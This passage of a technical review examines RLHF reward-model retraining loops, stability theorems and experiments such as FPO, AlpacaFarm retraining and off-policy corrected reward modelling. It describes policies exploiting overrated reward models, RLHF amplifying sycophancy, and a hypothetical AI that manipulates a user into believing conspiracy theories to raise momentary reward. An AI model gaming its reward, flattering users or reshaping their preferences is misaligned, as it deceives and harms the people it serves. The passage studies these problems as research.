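A squared length cannot be negative, so this relaxed penalty always marks down overrated responses and marks up underrated ones. The second simplification saves computation, but it also removes the effect of one response on the scores of others, and that effect is what made the terse answers advantageous. Experiments with the relaxed penalty therefore cannot show what a policy with exact foresight would do.

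The relaxed penalty also contains U, which a developer cannot look up during training. The paper therefore offers a second version, the lookahead penalty, which replaces the unknown error with the latest change in the reward model's own score:

r_new(x, y) − r_old(x, y)

The method treats a response as overrated by the reward model if the last update lowered its score. This inference follows mathematically when the update was a small gradient step on that same response. For newly generated responses it is an extrapolation, and the method may penalise a response whose score the last update already corrected.

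### Experiments with small networks and a language model

In the main small-scale experiment, a response was a list of ten numbers, and its true worth peaked at 10 when the list matched a target. The reward model was a network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, it received five new ratings and trained on the latest 50. Under ordinary training, the policy approached the target and then drifted away. With the relaxed penalty, it came close to the target and stayed there, and the result held across five random seeds.

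Two simpler changes also worked. When Gauthier and colleagues widened the reward model's layers from 32 to 256 units, the collapse largely disappeared under ordinary training. Ordinary training also came close to the target when they let the small reward model keep training on every rating collected so far, although enlarging the store from one rating to 500 did not reliably help. Unlike the relaxed penalty, neither change gives the policy's trainer access to true worth. The collapse in this experiment seems to need a reward model that is too small for its task and that discards old data, and a developer can address both problems without anticipating the next reward model.

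The language-model experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, for 500 rounds with one prompt each. In each round, the policy wrote eight candidate answers of at most 32 tokens. Ordinary training chose the candidate with the highest reward-model score, while the FPO versions chose the one with the highest sum of score and penalty. The policy then trained on the chosen answer. The reward model was a DeBERTa model, and only its final layer could change. It learned from comparisons between the chosen answer and an answer from a frozen copy of the original Llama. That frozen copy also judged the comparisons.

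The three resulting policies then answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared their answers without being told which policy had produced each one.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
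| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first result is large, but relaxed FPO had more information than ordinary training. It used the judge's preferences on all eight candidates in every round, while ordinary training used them only on the answer it had chosen. The experiment has no control that gives ordinary training the extra judgements.

The judge scored each answer by the probability the frozen Llama assigned to its text, which is not a measure of truth. Using the judge on every candidate probably kept the policy closer to the original Llama, as a stronger KL penalty would, and that could explain some of the advantage on TruthfulQA. The evaluation did not include the original Llama, so it cannot show whether any of the three policies improved on it. Caution may also have helped the relaxed policy, because the evaluator was instructed to punish confident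 falsehoods. In the paper's sample answers, the relaxed policy sometimes declined easy questions, including one where it did not name the United Arab Emirates from a description that both other policies recognised.

The lookahead comparison is fairer, because that version used the judge no more often than ordinary training did. It correctly estimated whether the reward model was overrating a candidate 93 per cent of the time, and it changed which candidate won in 224 of the 500 rounds. But its advantage is small. The paper's one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.029, and a two-sided test would give 0.057. Both tests account for chance variation in the questions but not between training runs, and each policy was trained with only one random seed. Gauthier and colleagues, who ran the training on a laptop, describe the experiment as a proof of concept. Repeating the lookahead experiment with several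 seeds and with human comparisons would better show whether foresight helps a developer who cannot look up the right answer.

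## Whether repeated retraining settles, in theory and in experiment

Most developers collect new judgements, refit the reward model, train the policy again and hope that the changes get smaller. They don't choose a reward model by anticipating the policy, or train a policy to anticipate the refit. A stable reward model is therefore useful to them only if this loop converges to it, which may not happen under strong optimisation. In the quadratic example, a refit turns φ into 1 − ηφ/2, so each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by η/2 and reverses its sign. The distance halves every round when η = 1, but grows ninefold when η = 18. With η = 18, starting at 0.11, close to the stable value of 0.1, gives 0.01, then 0.91, then −7.19.

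### When refits get closer together

Perdomo and colleagues found conditions under which the loop converges. Let G(φ) be the reward model that a refit produces from the data that φ induces. Their Theorem 3.5 assumes a smooth and strongly convex loss, with constants β and γ, and data with sensitivity ε. Then, for any two reward models,

‖G(φ) − G(φ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) · ‖φ − φ′‖

If ε is below γ/β, refitting brings any two models closer together. There is then exactly one stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ (linear convergence).

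The proof makes precise the argument behind the convergence threshold in Miller and colleagues' example. At G(φ′), the loss on the data that φ′ induces has zero slope (leaving aside the edge of the permitted range). Switching to the data that φ induces changes that slope by at most βε‖φ − φ′‖, while strong convexity makes it at least γ times the distance to the new minimum, G(φ). Therefore

γ · ‖G(φ) − G(φ′)‖ ≤ size of the slope ≤ β · ε · ‖φ − φ′‖

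and dividing by γ gives the theorem. Setting φ′ to the stable model, which a refit returns unchanged, gives the rate of convergence.

For the coin that follows its forecast, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.2, so by the theorem the distance from the stable value should fall to a fifth of its previous size each round. The successive fits of 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248 are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002 away from that value. Convergence is much slower when εβ/γ is close to 1. At 0.9, cutting the distance a hundredfold could take up to about 46 rounds under the theorem. A developer who can run only four rounds needs a ratio of 0.32 or less for the same reduction.

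These figures assume unlimited data in each round. Perdomo and colleagues also prove a finite-sample version, which requires ε < γ/(2β) and guarantees only that the model gets close to the stable one. The number of samples needed per round grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

Their Example 3.4 shows that retraining can cycle forever when the data change abruptly with the forecast. A forecaster picks a number φ between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared difference between φ and the outcome. The outcome is 0 if φ is at least ½ and 1 if φ is lower. A forecaster who starts at 1 sees the outcome 0 and refits to 0, then sees the outcome 1 and refits to 1, and the cycle repeats. Each forecast in the cycle has a loss of 1, the worst possible. No stable forecast exists, because the best fit to the data is always on the other side of the threshold. There is still an optimal forecast,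 ½, which has a loss of ¼.

Smooth data are not enough either. In another of their examples, the loss is βyφ, with φ between −1 and 1, and using φ sets y to εφ. If φ is positive, y is positive too and refitting moves φ to −1, while a negative φ moves to 1. The stable value is 0, but retraining from any other value alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. The missing condition is strong convexity, since the loss is linear in φ.

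### Whether a reward model meets the conditions

The theorem requires the loss to be strongly convex on every individual example, and the Bradley–Terry loss is not. Its value on a single comparison depends only on the gap between two scores, so any change in the parameters that preserves this gap also preserves the loss. One such change adds a constant to every score. A developer could rule this out by fixing the average score for each prompt at zero, but with two or more parameters, some change always preserves the gap to first order.

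Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on the parameters, here (λ/2)‖φ‖². This raises γ to at least λ if the scores are linear in the parameters, as when a developer trains only the last layer of a network. When a developer trains the whole network, the loss is not convex, and a moderate penalty may not make it strongly convex. In that case, G(φ) is no longer a single reward model, and the theorem does not apply.

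A developer can't simply raise λ until ε falls below γ/β, because extra regularisation may eliminate the meaningful equilibria, as Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*. With a very large λ, the loop settles, but every refit gives nearly equal scores to all responses and the policy stays close to the reference policy, so the developer gains nothing from the stability.

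A stable model can exist even when retraining fails to find it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one exists for any finite ε if the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters lie in a closed and bounded convex set. But Anagnostides and colleagues prove that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Computer scientists think it unlikely that any efficient method exists for such problems. The result holds even for a squared loss and data that respond linearly to the model, but it concerns the worst case, and finding a stable model may be much easier for a particular reward model.

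### How far the policy moves when the scores change

Wolf and colleagues check the remaining condition, on ε, in an appendix. They argue that the map from reward models to data is generally not ε-sensitive for any ε, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy under PPO. They conclude that linear convergence is not guaranteed.

For a policy that solves the KL-penalised problem exactly, the first claim is too strong. Take one prompt and two reward models, r and r′, and let Δ be the largest difference between their scores for any response. Write h = r′ − r, and move gradually from one reward model to the other through r + s·h, with s going from 0 to 1. Differentiating the exact solution gives the rate at which the probability of each response changes:

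dπ_s(y)/ds = (1/τ) · π_s(y) · (h(y) − E_s[h])

where E_s is the average over the policy π_s. The total variation distance (TV) between two policies is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no response in common. Adding up the changes along the path gives

TV(π_r, π_r′) ≤ (1/2τ) · ∫ E_s|h − E_s[h]| ds

Since h always lies between −Δ and Δ, its standard deviation is at most Δ, and its average distance from its mean is no larger than that. So

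TV(π_r, π_r′) ≤ Δ/(2τ)

When the difference between the scores is small, the same constant can also be derived from the KL divergence. A lemma in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the KL divergence between two such policies by a multiple of the variance of h divided by τ², and the multiple approaches ½ as h shrinks. By Pinsker's inequality, listed in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), TV is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Combining the two bounds gives Δ/(2τ).

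The policy therefore responds continuously to the scores for any positive τ. The best policy can jump only at τ = 0, where it always gives the highest-scoring response and a tiny change in the scores can alter which response that is. But at the penalty of 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used, the bound is 5,000Δ, which is uninformative once Δ reaches 0.0002 because the distance between two policies is at most 1.

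The bound reflects a real sensitivity to small changes in the scores. If two responses are equally likely, raising one score by 0.0002 and lowering the other by the same amount gives the first response a probability of 98 per cent. Chance produces much bigger changes. An estimate of the score gap between two equally good responses from 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of about 0.063. Under the exact solution, the policy would then almost always give whichever response happened to score higher in the latest batch, and the next batch could reverse the choice.

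Passing from this bound to ε takes four more steps:

- A comparison contains two responses. If the policy writes them independently, the distribution of pairs moves at most twice as far as the policy does, which gives Δ/τ. Verdicts add nothing if people judge a given pair the same way as before.
- The developer averages over prompts. If the prompts stay fixed, this can't increase the distance.
- The theorem uses the earth mover's distance, which is at most TV multiplied by the largest distance between two examples. Texts have no natural distance, so the simplest choice is to put any two different examples one unit apart. The two measures are then equal.
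- The scores must change by a limited amount when the parameters change. If Δ is at most K‖φ − φ′‖, then ε is at most K/τ. For a neural network, K may be very large, and it may be finite only on a bounded set of parameters.

A case with simple constants shows how demanding the theorem then becomes. Let the score be φ·f(x, y), where the feature vector f has length at most 1, and let the refit include the penalty λ. Then K is 1. Apart from the penalty, the slope of the loss on one comparison has length at most 2, so the slopes on two comparisons differ by at most 4, which serves as β. The condition ε < γ/β becomes τ > 4/λ. But the penalty also limits the length of φ to 2/λ, so the scores of any two responses differ by at most 4/λ, which is less than τ. A bound in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) then implies that training cannot make any response more than e (about 2.7) times as likely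 as it was under the reference policy. With these constants, the theorem guarantees convergence only when the policy changes little in response to the reward model.

So Wolf and colleagues are right that the theorem guarantees nothing about their loop, even though the exact map has a finite ε. The exact solution also describes their policies poorly. At the KL divergence of 200 nats that their policies reached, a penalty coefficient of 0.0001 subtracts only 0.02 points from the reward. The length of the training run must have limited the policy far more than the penalty did, and a short run may respond much less sharply to small changes in the scores than the exact solution does.

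Retraining can settle even when the sensitivity ε is large. Under the four assumptions of the ideal refit, one refit is enough however hard the policy optimises, because the same reward model fits the data from every policy. Sensitivity matters when no single reward model fits all of that data, as in the quadratic example.

### Stability for a mixture of reward models

Work from 2026 drops the conditions on the data altogether by changing what has to be stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* considers a developer who deploys the models φ₁ to φ_T in turn and afterwards picks one of them at random whenever a prediction is needed. This mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the data that all of them induced:

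(1/T) · Σ L(φ_t, φ_t) ≤ min over φ′ of (1/T) · Σ L(φ_t, φ′) + a small error

The error is the average regret, where regret is the difference between the total loss of the models the developer used and the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm makes the average regret approach zero even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. A population or policy that responds to the model is no harder to handle than such an opponent, so the guarantee applies there too. It allows the data to change abruptly and requires only that the losses be bounded. Another theorem covers data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, as they do when developers continue training the last round's policy.

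Ordinary retraining qualifies if the developer pools the data from all rounds. For a strongly convex loss whose slope never exceeds C, the expected error is then at most

(C²/2γ) · (log T + 1)/T

The second factor is 0.60 after four rounds and 0.056 after a hundred. For the logarithmic loss without a penalty, the error of a more complex algorithm shrinks in proportion to d · log T / T, where d is the number of parameters and T is the number of rounds. This loss is the Bradley–Terry loss when scores are linear in the parameters.

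With pooling, the forecaster that alternated between 1 and 0 instead produces the forecasts 1, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, 3⁄7 and so on, which approach the optimal value of ½. None of these forecasts fits the data it produces, because the outcome is 0 when the forecast is ½ and 1 when it is below ½. The mixture of forecasts is stable only because the outcomes over the whole history are half 0 and half 1, and no single forecast does much better than ½ on that record.

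A developer who relied on mixture stability, the weaker notion, would have to keep every policy and choose one at random for each conversation, and any one of them might be exploiting its own reward model. Mixture stability rules out only the mistakes that one fixed reward model could have avoided across all the rounds. It also doesn't require the policies to perform well. In the quadratic example with η = 18, a developer who starts at 0.11 and pools all the ratings gets 0.010, 0.017, 0.037 and then 0.100, and later refits stay within 0.002 of 0.1. Pooling makes a divergent loop converge, but to the stable model whose policy gives a response worth 0.18 when 0.5 was available.

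*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number of rounds. For convex losses, its method finds a stable mixture in roughly d · log(1/error) deployments, where d is the number of parameters, and Farina and Perdomo prove that some problems need about that many when the required error is small. In RLHF, each deployment means training a policy and collecting judgements on it, so the method is impractical when d is in the tens of millions. They also show that if εβ/γ is at most 1, a developer can use one model instead of a mixture, because averaging the parameters of a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture gives a single stable model. This is the same condition that strongly optimised policies break.

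### Four rounds of retraining on AlpacaFarm

The theory guarantees little for real reward models, so the best evidence on whether the loop settles comes from running it. Wolf and colleagues did this with AlpacaFarm, a dataset of 52,000 instructions for simulating RLHF. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia language model, which they first fine-tuned on example answers. The reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model replaced the human judges.

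In each round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model from the same starting checkpoint every time, then trained the policy for 6,000 steps of PPO. Every 300 steps, they compared the two reward models' scores on responses to 2,000 held-out instructions. They ran four rounds and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

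They varied what each round carried over from earlier ones:

| Carried over | Options | Results by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The newest batch, an equal sample from every batch, or all batches pooled | Pooling gave the highest gold scores, and sampling did slightly better than the newest batch alone |
| Reward models | The newest, the average or lowest score of all so far, or one model with averaged parameters | Little difference among the smaller models. Taking the average or lowest score gained most from larger models and approached the results of pooling |
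| Starting policy | The initial policy, the last round's policy, or a blend | The initial policy was the most reliable, the blend improved steadily, and the last policy did worst |

When training used pooled data and restarted from the initial policy, the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round. After one round, the gold score collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point, falling below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those divergences. Some overoptimisation remained in every configuration.

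The gains became small after three rounds for most methods. That is thin evidence of a plateau, because only one more round followed.

The advantage of pooling may also come mostly from having more data, rather than from including old data. By the fourth round, a pooled reward model was trained on 4,000 comparisons, compared with 1,000 under the other two options. Wolf and colleagues connect the result to earlier findings that more data reduce overoptimisation. When they held the amount of data constant, mixing in old batches helped only slightly. A test with 4,000 new comparisons in the last round would separate the two explanations.

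Continuing from the last round's policy failed most clearly. Those policies overoptimised early, and later reward models did not correct this. Their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that prolonged training had left the policy with little variety in its responses. Low variety probably also hurts the refit of the reward model, because the judge cannot prefer better responses that the policy no longer writes. Blending the old and new policies' parameters helped on average but did not recover the runs that had overoptimised most.

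Four rounds of training took about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100 for each seed and configuration, and scoring the results with the gold model took about 18 hours more. Eight seeds of one configuration therefore needed about 280 hours of training, even though the policy was far smaller than those companies deploy.

### Whether those runs approached a stable reward model

When each refit pools old data with new, retraining can settle on a model that is not stable. Suppose half the data in every refit of the coin's forecast are old flips, from when the forecast had no influence and 70 per cent landed heads. The fits then converge to 0.222 instead of 0.25. That forecast gives heads a 72.2 per cent chance, but the coin now lands heads 74.4 per cent of the time, so the model is not stable even though further refits of this kind return it unchanged.

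In the fourth round of Wolf and colleagues' pooled runs, a quarter of the comparisons came from the initial policy and a quarter from each of the next three. If such a loop ran for very many rounds and the policies converged, comparisons from the early policies would become a negligible share of the data. The limit would then be a stable model, provided that the data varied continuously with the scores, but four rounds are far from that limit.

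The configuration closest to the theory uses only the newest batch and the newest reward model, and restarts from the initial policy. The researchers ran short of computing time and obtained four seeds for this configuration, compared with eight for each of the others.

They did not test any of the final reward models for stability. A test would have involved collecting comparisons from the fourth policy, fitting a trial reward model to some of them, and comparing its loss with the deployed model's loss on the rest. This would have required no further policy training, and the gold model could have labeled the comparisons.

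A plateau in the gold score cannot replace that test, because the score can stay flat while the reward model keeps changing. In the quadratic example with η = 2, a developer who starts at φ = 0.3 refits to 0.7, then back to 0.3, and so on. The policy's responses alternate between 0.6 and 1.4, which have the same true worth, 0.42.

Another of the study's measurements comes somewhat closer. Wolf and colleagues rescaled the scores of the trained and gold reward models to the same mean and variance, then measured how much the two distributions differed. In the pooled runs, the difference fell as the policy approached the kind of responses in the reward model's training data and rose again as the policy moved past them. This happened in all four rounds, most sharply in the first. If the reward model had been stable under strict refitting, the new policy would have ended up where the last one did,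 so the continued rise suggests that the loop was still moving. When the reward model used only the newest batch, the difference stayed low throughout the final round, which is more encouraging. But two reward models can have identical score distributions and still rank the responses in opposite orders, so neither result establishes whether the loop had settled.

The study also did not estimate how far its reward models were from a prediction-optimal or value-optimal one. It showed that more rounds brought better policies in this setting, which matters more to most developers than convergence does. It did not show whether another reward model would have produced a much better policy.

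Related work supports fitting the reward model to the current policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeatedly improved the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's responses without collecting new data. The policy reached a higher final reward than one trained with standard PPO, which stopped improving early. Since the amount of data was the same, this result does not confound newer data with more data, as the pooled runs do. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, ran repeated rounds of RLHF on policies whose better answers also carried an unwanted bias. They found that retraining did not remove the bias without lowering answer quality.

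## When the stable and the best reward model coincide, and what separates them

Retraining can converge to a poor reward model. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (Zhao, 2022) studies the special case where one reward model is both stable and prediction-optimal. In that case, if mixture dominance holds and the sensitivity is low enough, gradient descent on the induced prediction loss leads towards the optimum. The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that the stable and optimal models coincide.

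Under the four assumptions of the ideal refit, a stable reward model reproduces the judges' scores. If those scores measure true worth and the developer's objective includes the KL penalty, the resulting policy maximises exactly what the developer wants, so no other reward model can give a higher policy value. The stable and the best reward model can differ when one of these conditions fails.

### A reward model too simple to be right everywhere

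In the quadratic example, the reward model's line had to pass through zero, so it generally could not match both the worth of the policy's response and the slope of the worth there. The conflict disappears if the reward model gives response a the score φa + b, where b is an intercept, and the policy varies its responses a little.

A KL penalty can produce the variation. Suppose the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Under the exact solution, training moves the mean to ηφ, where η = 0.01/τ, and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The intercept doesn't affect the policy, because it adds the same amount to every score.

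People again rate each response at its true worth. If the policy's average response is m, a response m + δ is worth

U(m + δ) = U(m) + (1 − m)δ − δ²/2

The refit fits the best straight line to these ratings. Because the spread is symmetric, δ² is uncorrelated with δ, and the line's slope is 1 − m, the same as the slope of U at m. A stable model must therefore satisfy φ = 1 − ηφ. At η = 18, this gives φ = 1/19 and an average response of 18/19, where U is 0.499. Without the intercept, the stable response was 1.8, where U is 0.18. The reward model is still misspecified because it is linear and U is curved, but its slope now gives the correct direction of improvement, which is enough for the policy.

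Plain retraining does not reach this model. Each refit turns φ into 1 − 18φ, so φ moves from 0.06 to −0.08 and then to 2.44. The distance from the stable value grows 18-fold each round, twice the factor without the intercept. To converge, the developer has to damp the loop by moving φ only a fraction α of the way to its refitted value. Damped retraining converges if α is below 2/19, about 0.105, and reaches the stable value in one step if α = 1/19.

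Each damped step moves the average response by 18α times the slope of

U(m) − m²/36

which is true worth minus the penalty. The developer therefore climbs towards the best policy using only ratings of current responses. If the worth curve had two peaks, however, the climb could end at the lower one, and the stable model there would not be value-optimal.

In the simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, a wider reward model also removed most of the collapse. But extra capacity doesn't help when the comparisons lack the necessary information, and comparisons don't record how much better one action is than another. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which judges always value action A at 1. They recognise that action B is worth 10 in 40 per cent of cases, but overlook its value in the rest and rate it 0. B therefore wins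 40 per cent of comparisons with A, and a Bradley–Terry reward model of any size scores A 0.41 points higher. Comparisons collected under any policy give the same result, so the reward model is stable. A strongly optimised policy then always chooses A, even though the judges value B at 4 on average.

The same survey treats disagreement between people as another fundamental source of misspecification. In three large projects, annotators agreed with one another or with the researchers 63 to 77 per cent of the time. Fitting a single reward model to their judgements treats the differences as noise, and the model learns the majority's preference.

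### Responses the policy no longer gives

Even a reward model that could represent the judges' preferences exactly has to learn them from the responses in its data. In the earlier two-response example, people approve of A 70 per cent of the time and of B 5 per cent. In this version, the policy always gives the response with the higher predicted approval.

| Reward model | q_A | q_B | Policy's answer | Approval | Induced prediction loss |
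|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70 | 0.05 | A | 70% | 0.611 |
| Underrates A | 0.04 | 0.05 | B | 5% | 0.199 |

Both reward models are stable. The second predicts approval of B correctly, and the policy never gives A, so no new judgement can show that its q_A of 0.04 is wrong. Any other value of q_A below 0.05 would also be stable. The second model is also prediction-optimal, because its whole loss comes from the randomness of people's verdicts on B. A larger batch of judgements wouldn't help, because they would all concern B.

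Such a policy corresponds to τ = 0. With the earlier example's divisor of 0.005, the policy would give A in 12 per cent of answers for these same scores, and the next refit would correct the mistake. With a divisor of 0.0005, A would appear about once in 485 million answers. The proof that all stable models train the same policy would still apply, but no developer could collect enough data to benefit from it.

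*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how errors can build up when developers train the reward model and the policy together. Overrated features become more common in the feedback data while underrated ones disappear, and the errors can become hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied responses. In the two-response example, underrating A is the error that lasts, because the policy stops producing A and the judges can no longer correct its score. Overrating B gets corrected, because the policy fills the next batch with B and the judges mark it down. The survey also cites several studies in which reinforcement learning made a model's samples less diverse, so losing responses like A is a realistic worry.

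The developer's method of refitting also affects whether the mistake persists. If each refit continues from the current parameters, q_A stays at 0.04. Wolf and colleagues instead trained every reward model from the same starting checkpoint. If a fresh reward model predicts 50 per cent approval for any response missing from its data, then after a batch of B answers it rates B at 0.05 and A at 0.50. The policy therefore switches to A, and the next refit raises A's rating to its true rate of 0.70. But if the fresh model started at 80 per cent, the loop would alternate between A and B forever, because the model would always rate the response missing from the last batch higher. A neural network has no fixed default score, and its score for an unseen response depends on the other responses in its training data.

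A more reliable remedy is to collect some judgements on responses that the policy would not choose. If one annotated answer in 100 came from a reference policy that gives A half the time, a batch of 1,000 would contain about five A answers. The chance that people would reject all five is 0.2 per cent. Only annotators would need to see these answers, so the policy's users would not be affected.

### Too few judgements, or old ones

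Limited data add error to the refit even when the policy still gives every response that matters. In the quadratic example with an intercept, suppose ratings scatter around the true worth with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 1,000 ratings, the standard error of the fitted slope is then 0.16. Training multiplies an error in φ by 18, so a typical error would shift the average response by 2.8. Damping the refit with α = 1/19 cuts that shift to 0.15. The reward model then stays near the stable one but keeps changing slightly with each refit.

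Developers can save money by reusing old judgements, but those judgements are of an earlier policy's responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes overoptimisation to the mismatch between those responses and the current policy's. This is a case of covariate shift, in which the inputs to a model change between training and use but the right answer for each input stays the same. A misspecified reward model cannot match the judges on every response, so the version that fits best on the initial policy's responses is usually not the best one for the current policy's. The problem would remain even with unlimited data from the initial policy, but not if the reward model could match the judges everywhere.

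The paper's remedy, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), refits the reward model to the original comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to write. The weight of a pair is

π_now(y₀ | x) · π_now(y₁ | x) / (π_init(y₀ | x) · π_init(y₁ | x))

The probability of the verdict cancels out of the weight, because people judge a given pair the same way whichever policy generated it. With unlimited data, the weighted fit gives the same result as refitting on new judgements of the current policy's outputs. With limited data, the paper's bound on the remaining error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so if that weight is ten times larger, the same guarantee requires about 100 times as many comparisons.

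Such weights can be extreme. Suppose the developer in the quadratic example had only ratings of the reference policy's responses, which cluster around 0, and wanted to estimate the slope of the worth near 18/19. With reweighting, the developer would need roughly 10³⁹ old ratings to replace each new one.

In their language-model experiments, the researchers therefore made the weights nearly equal. They used a formula that limits the ratio to 10, then raised the result to the power 0.001, so no comparison could count for more than 1.0023 times its ordinary weight. A comparison that had become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the current policy would still have a weight of 0.90.

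The experiments tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chat instructions, with an eight-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judges. The policy trained in stages of 100,000 samples, and the reward model was refitted between stages. The table gives the share of answers that the gold model preferred to the dataset's reference answers.

| Task and policy | Standard training | OCRM, three stages |
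|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B (average of three seeds) | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent.

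Much of this gain seems to come from the KL penalty, which OCRM measures from the latest policy after each stage instead of from the initial one. In a test with one seed, standard training won 59.6 per cent of comparisons. Changing only the penalty's reference policy raised this to 67.5 per cent, and the full method reached 71.7 per cent, so about two-thirds of the improvement needed no new reward model. If each stage is solved exactly, three stages with a moving reference and an unchanged reward model are equivalent to one stage with a third of the penalty. Weakening the penalty in standard training also helped, but didn't match OCRM.

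The remaining four points are weak evidence for reweighting. The win rates in the three-seed experiment had standard deviations of about two to three points, and the ablation had no run with a new reward model fitted to unweighted comparisons. Because the actual weights were nearly equal, a new reward model with different random errors might alone have stopped the policy exploiting the old one's mistakes. Powers between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates from 70.0 to 74.3 per cent with no upward trend, so stronger correction did not clearly help. A small simulation with two-dimensional responses is better evidence for the correction, because it used the full weights. The policy came close to the optimum in three stages, while standard training stagnated.

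OCRM's refit targets stability, because if the loop settled with exact weights and unlimited data, it would end at a stable reward model. The researchers judge success by the gold model's preferences, which measure policy value, and they acknowledge that the correction does not guarantee an optimal policy. Reweighting would not change the reward model that depended only on length, because comparisons from every policy favored long answers by the same margin.

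Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, offer another way to reuse old judgements. They train a reward model to predict judgements of old responses while making its internal representations of old and new responses hard to tell apart. The new responses need no judgements. They bound the error on new responses by the error on old ones plus a term proportional to the earth mover's distance between the two sets. In one test, they trained on Reddit answers rewritten in formal English and tested on the originals, which contained slang and misspellings. Accuracy rose from 67.1 to 70.3 per cent. A strongly optimised policy poses a harder problem than this difference in style, because optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates, and the old judgements may contain no evidence of their flaws.

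### Judges who are biased or whose preferences change

Judges can also prefer wrong answers, and a perfect refit then reproduces their mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that optimisation shifts the policy towards endorsing the user's beliefs if, among the initial policy's answers, those that do so score higher on average. The shift can be large even when the difference in score is small. If the initial policy agrees with a mistaken user half the time, τ is 0.1, and agreement adds 0.1 points to otherwise equal scores, the trained policy agrees 73 per cent of the time.

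Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents the increase. To use it, a developer must already know that the judges are wrong to favour agreement.

A harder problem arises when the policy changes what people prefer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person as having a cognitive state that includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, and an AI system's actions can move the person between states.

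In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if he came to believe them he would want to see more. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. An AI system that maximises Bob's reward as he judges it at each moment will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it has at least three steps. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, and Carroll and colleagues call such problems normatively ambiguous.

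The two-response example can become ambiguous in the same way. Suppose that people who have grown used to B come to like it:

| People used to | Approval of A | Approval of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 5% |
| B | 60% | 80% |

There are now two stable reward models, one for each row, and each is accurate about both responses. People used to A judge the policy that gives A to be much better, while people used to B prefer the other policy. If each group judges the policy it has, B scores 80 and A scores 70, and B also has the lower induced prediction loss, 0.500 against 0.611. Which reward model is value-optimal depends on whose judgement counts, and the developer has to decide that. A larger reward model, wider coverage or more data would not settle it.

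Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding and find faults in all of them. They think standard RLHF is most like judging by people's final preferences, because annotators compare responses after reading them, when the responses may already have influenced the annotators. Judging by initial preferences can also go wrong. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life, so an assistant that served his original ambition would make him miserable. A more cautious rule accepts a policy only if the person, in every reachable state, would like it at least as much as having the AI system do nothing, but in Bob's case the only policy that meets this condition is doing nothing.

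They also warn that periodic retraining may not undo such influence. Once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he will ask for more of them, and retraining will confirm the reward model that led him to believe them.

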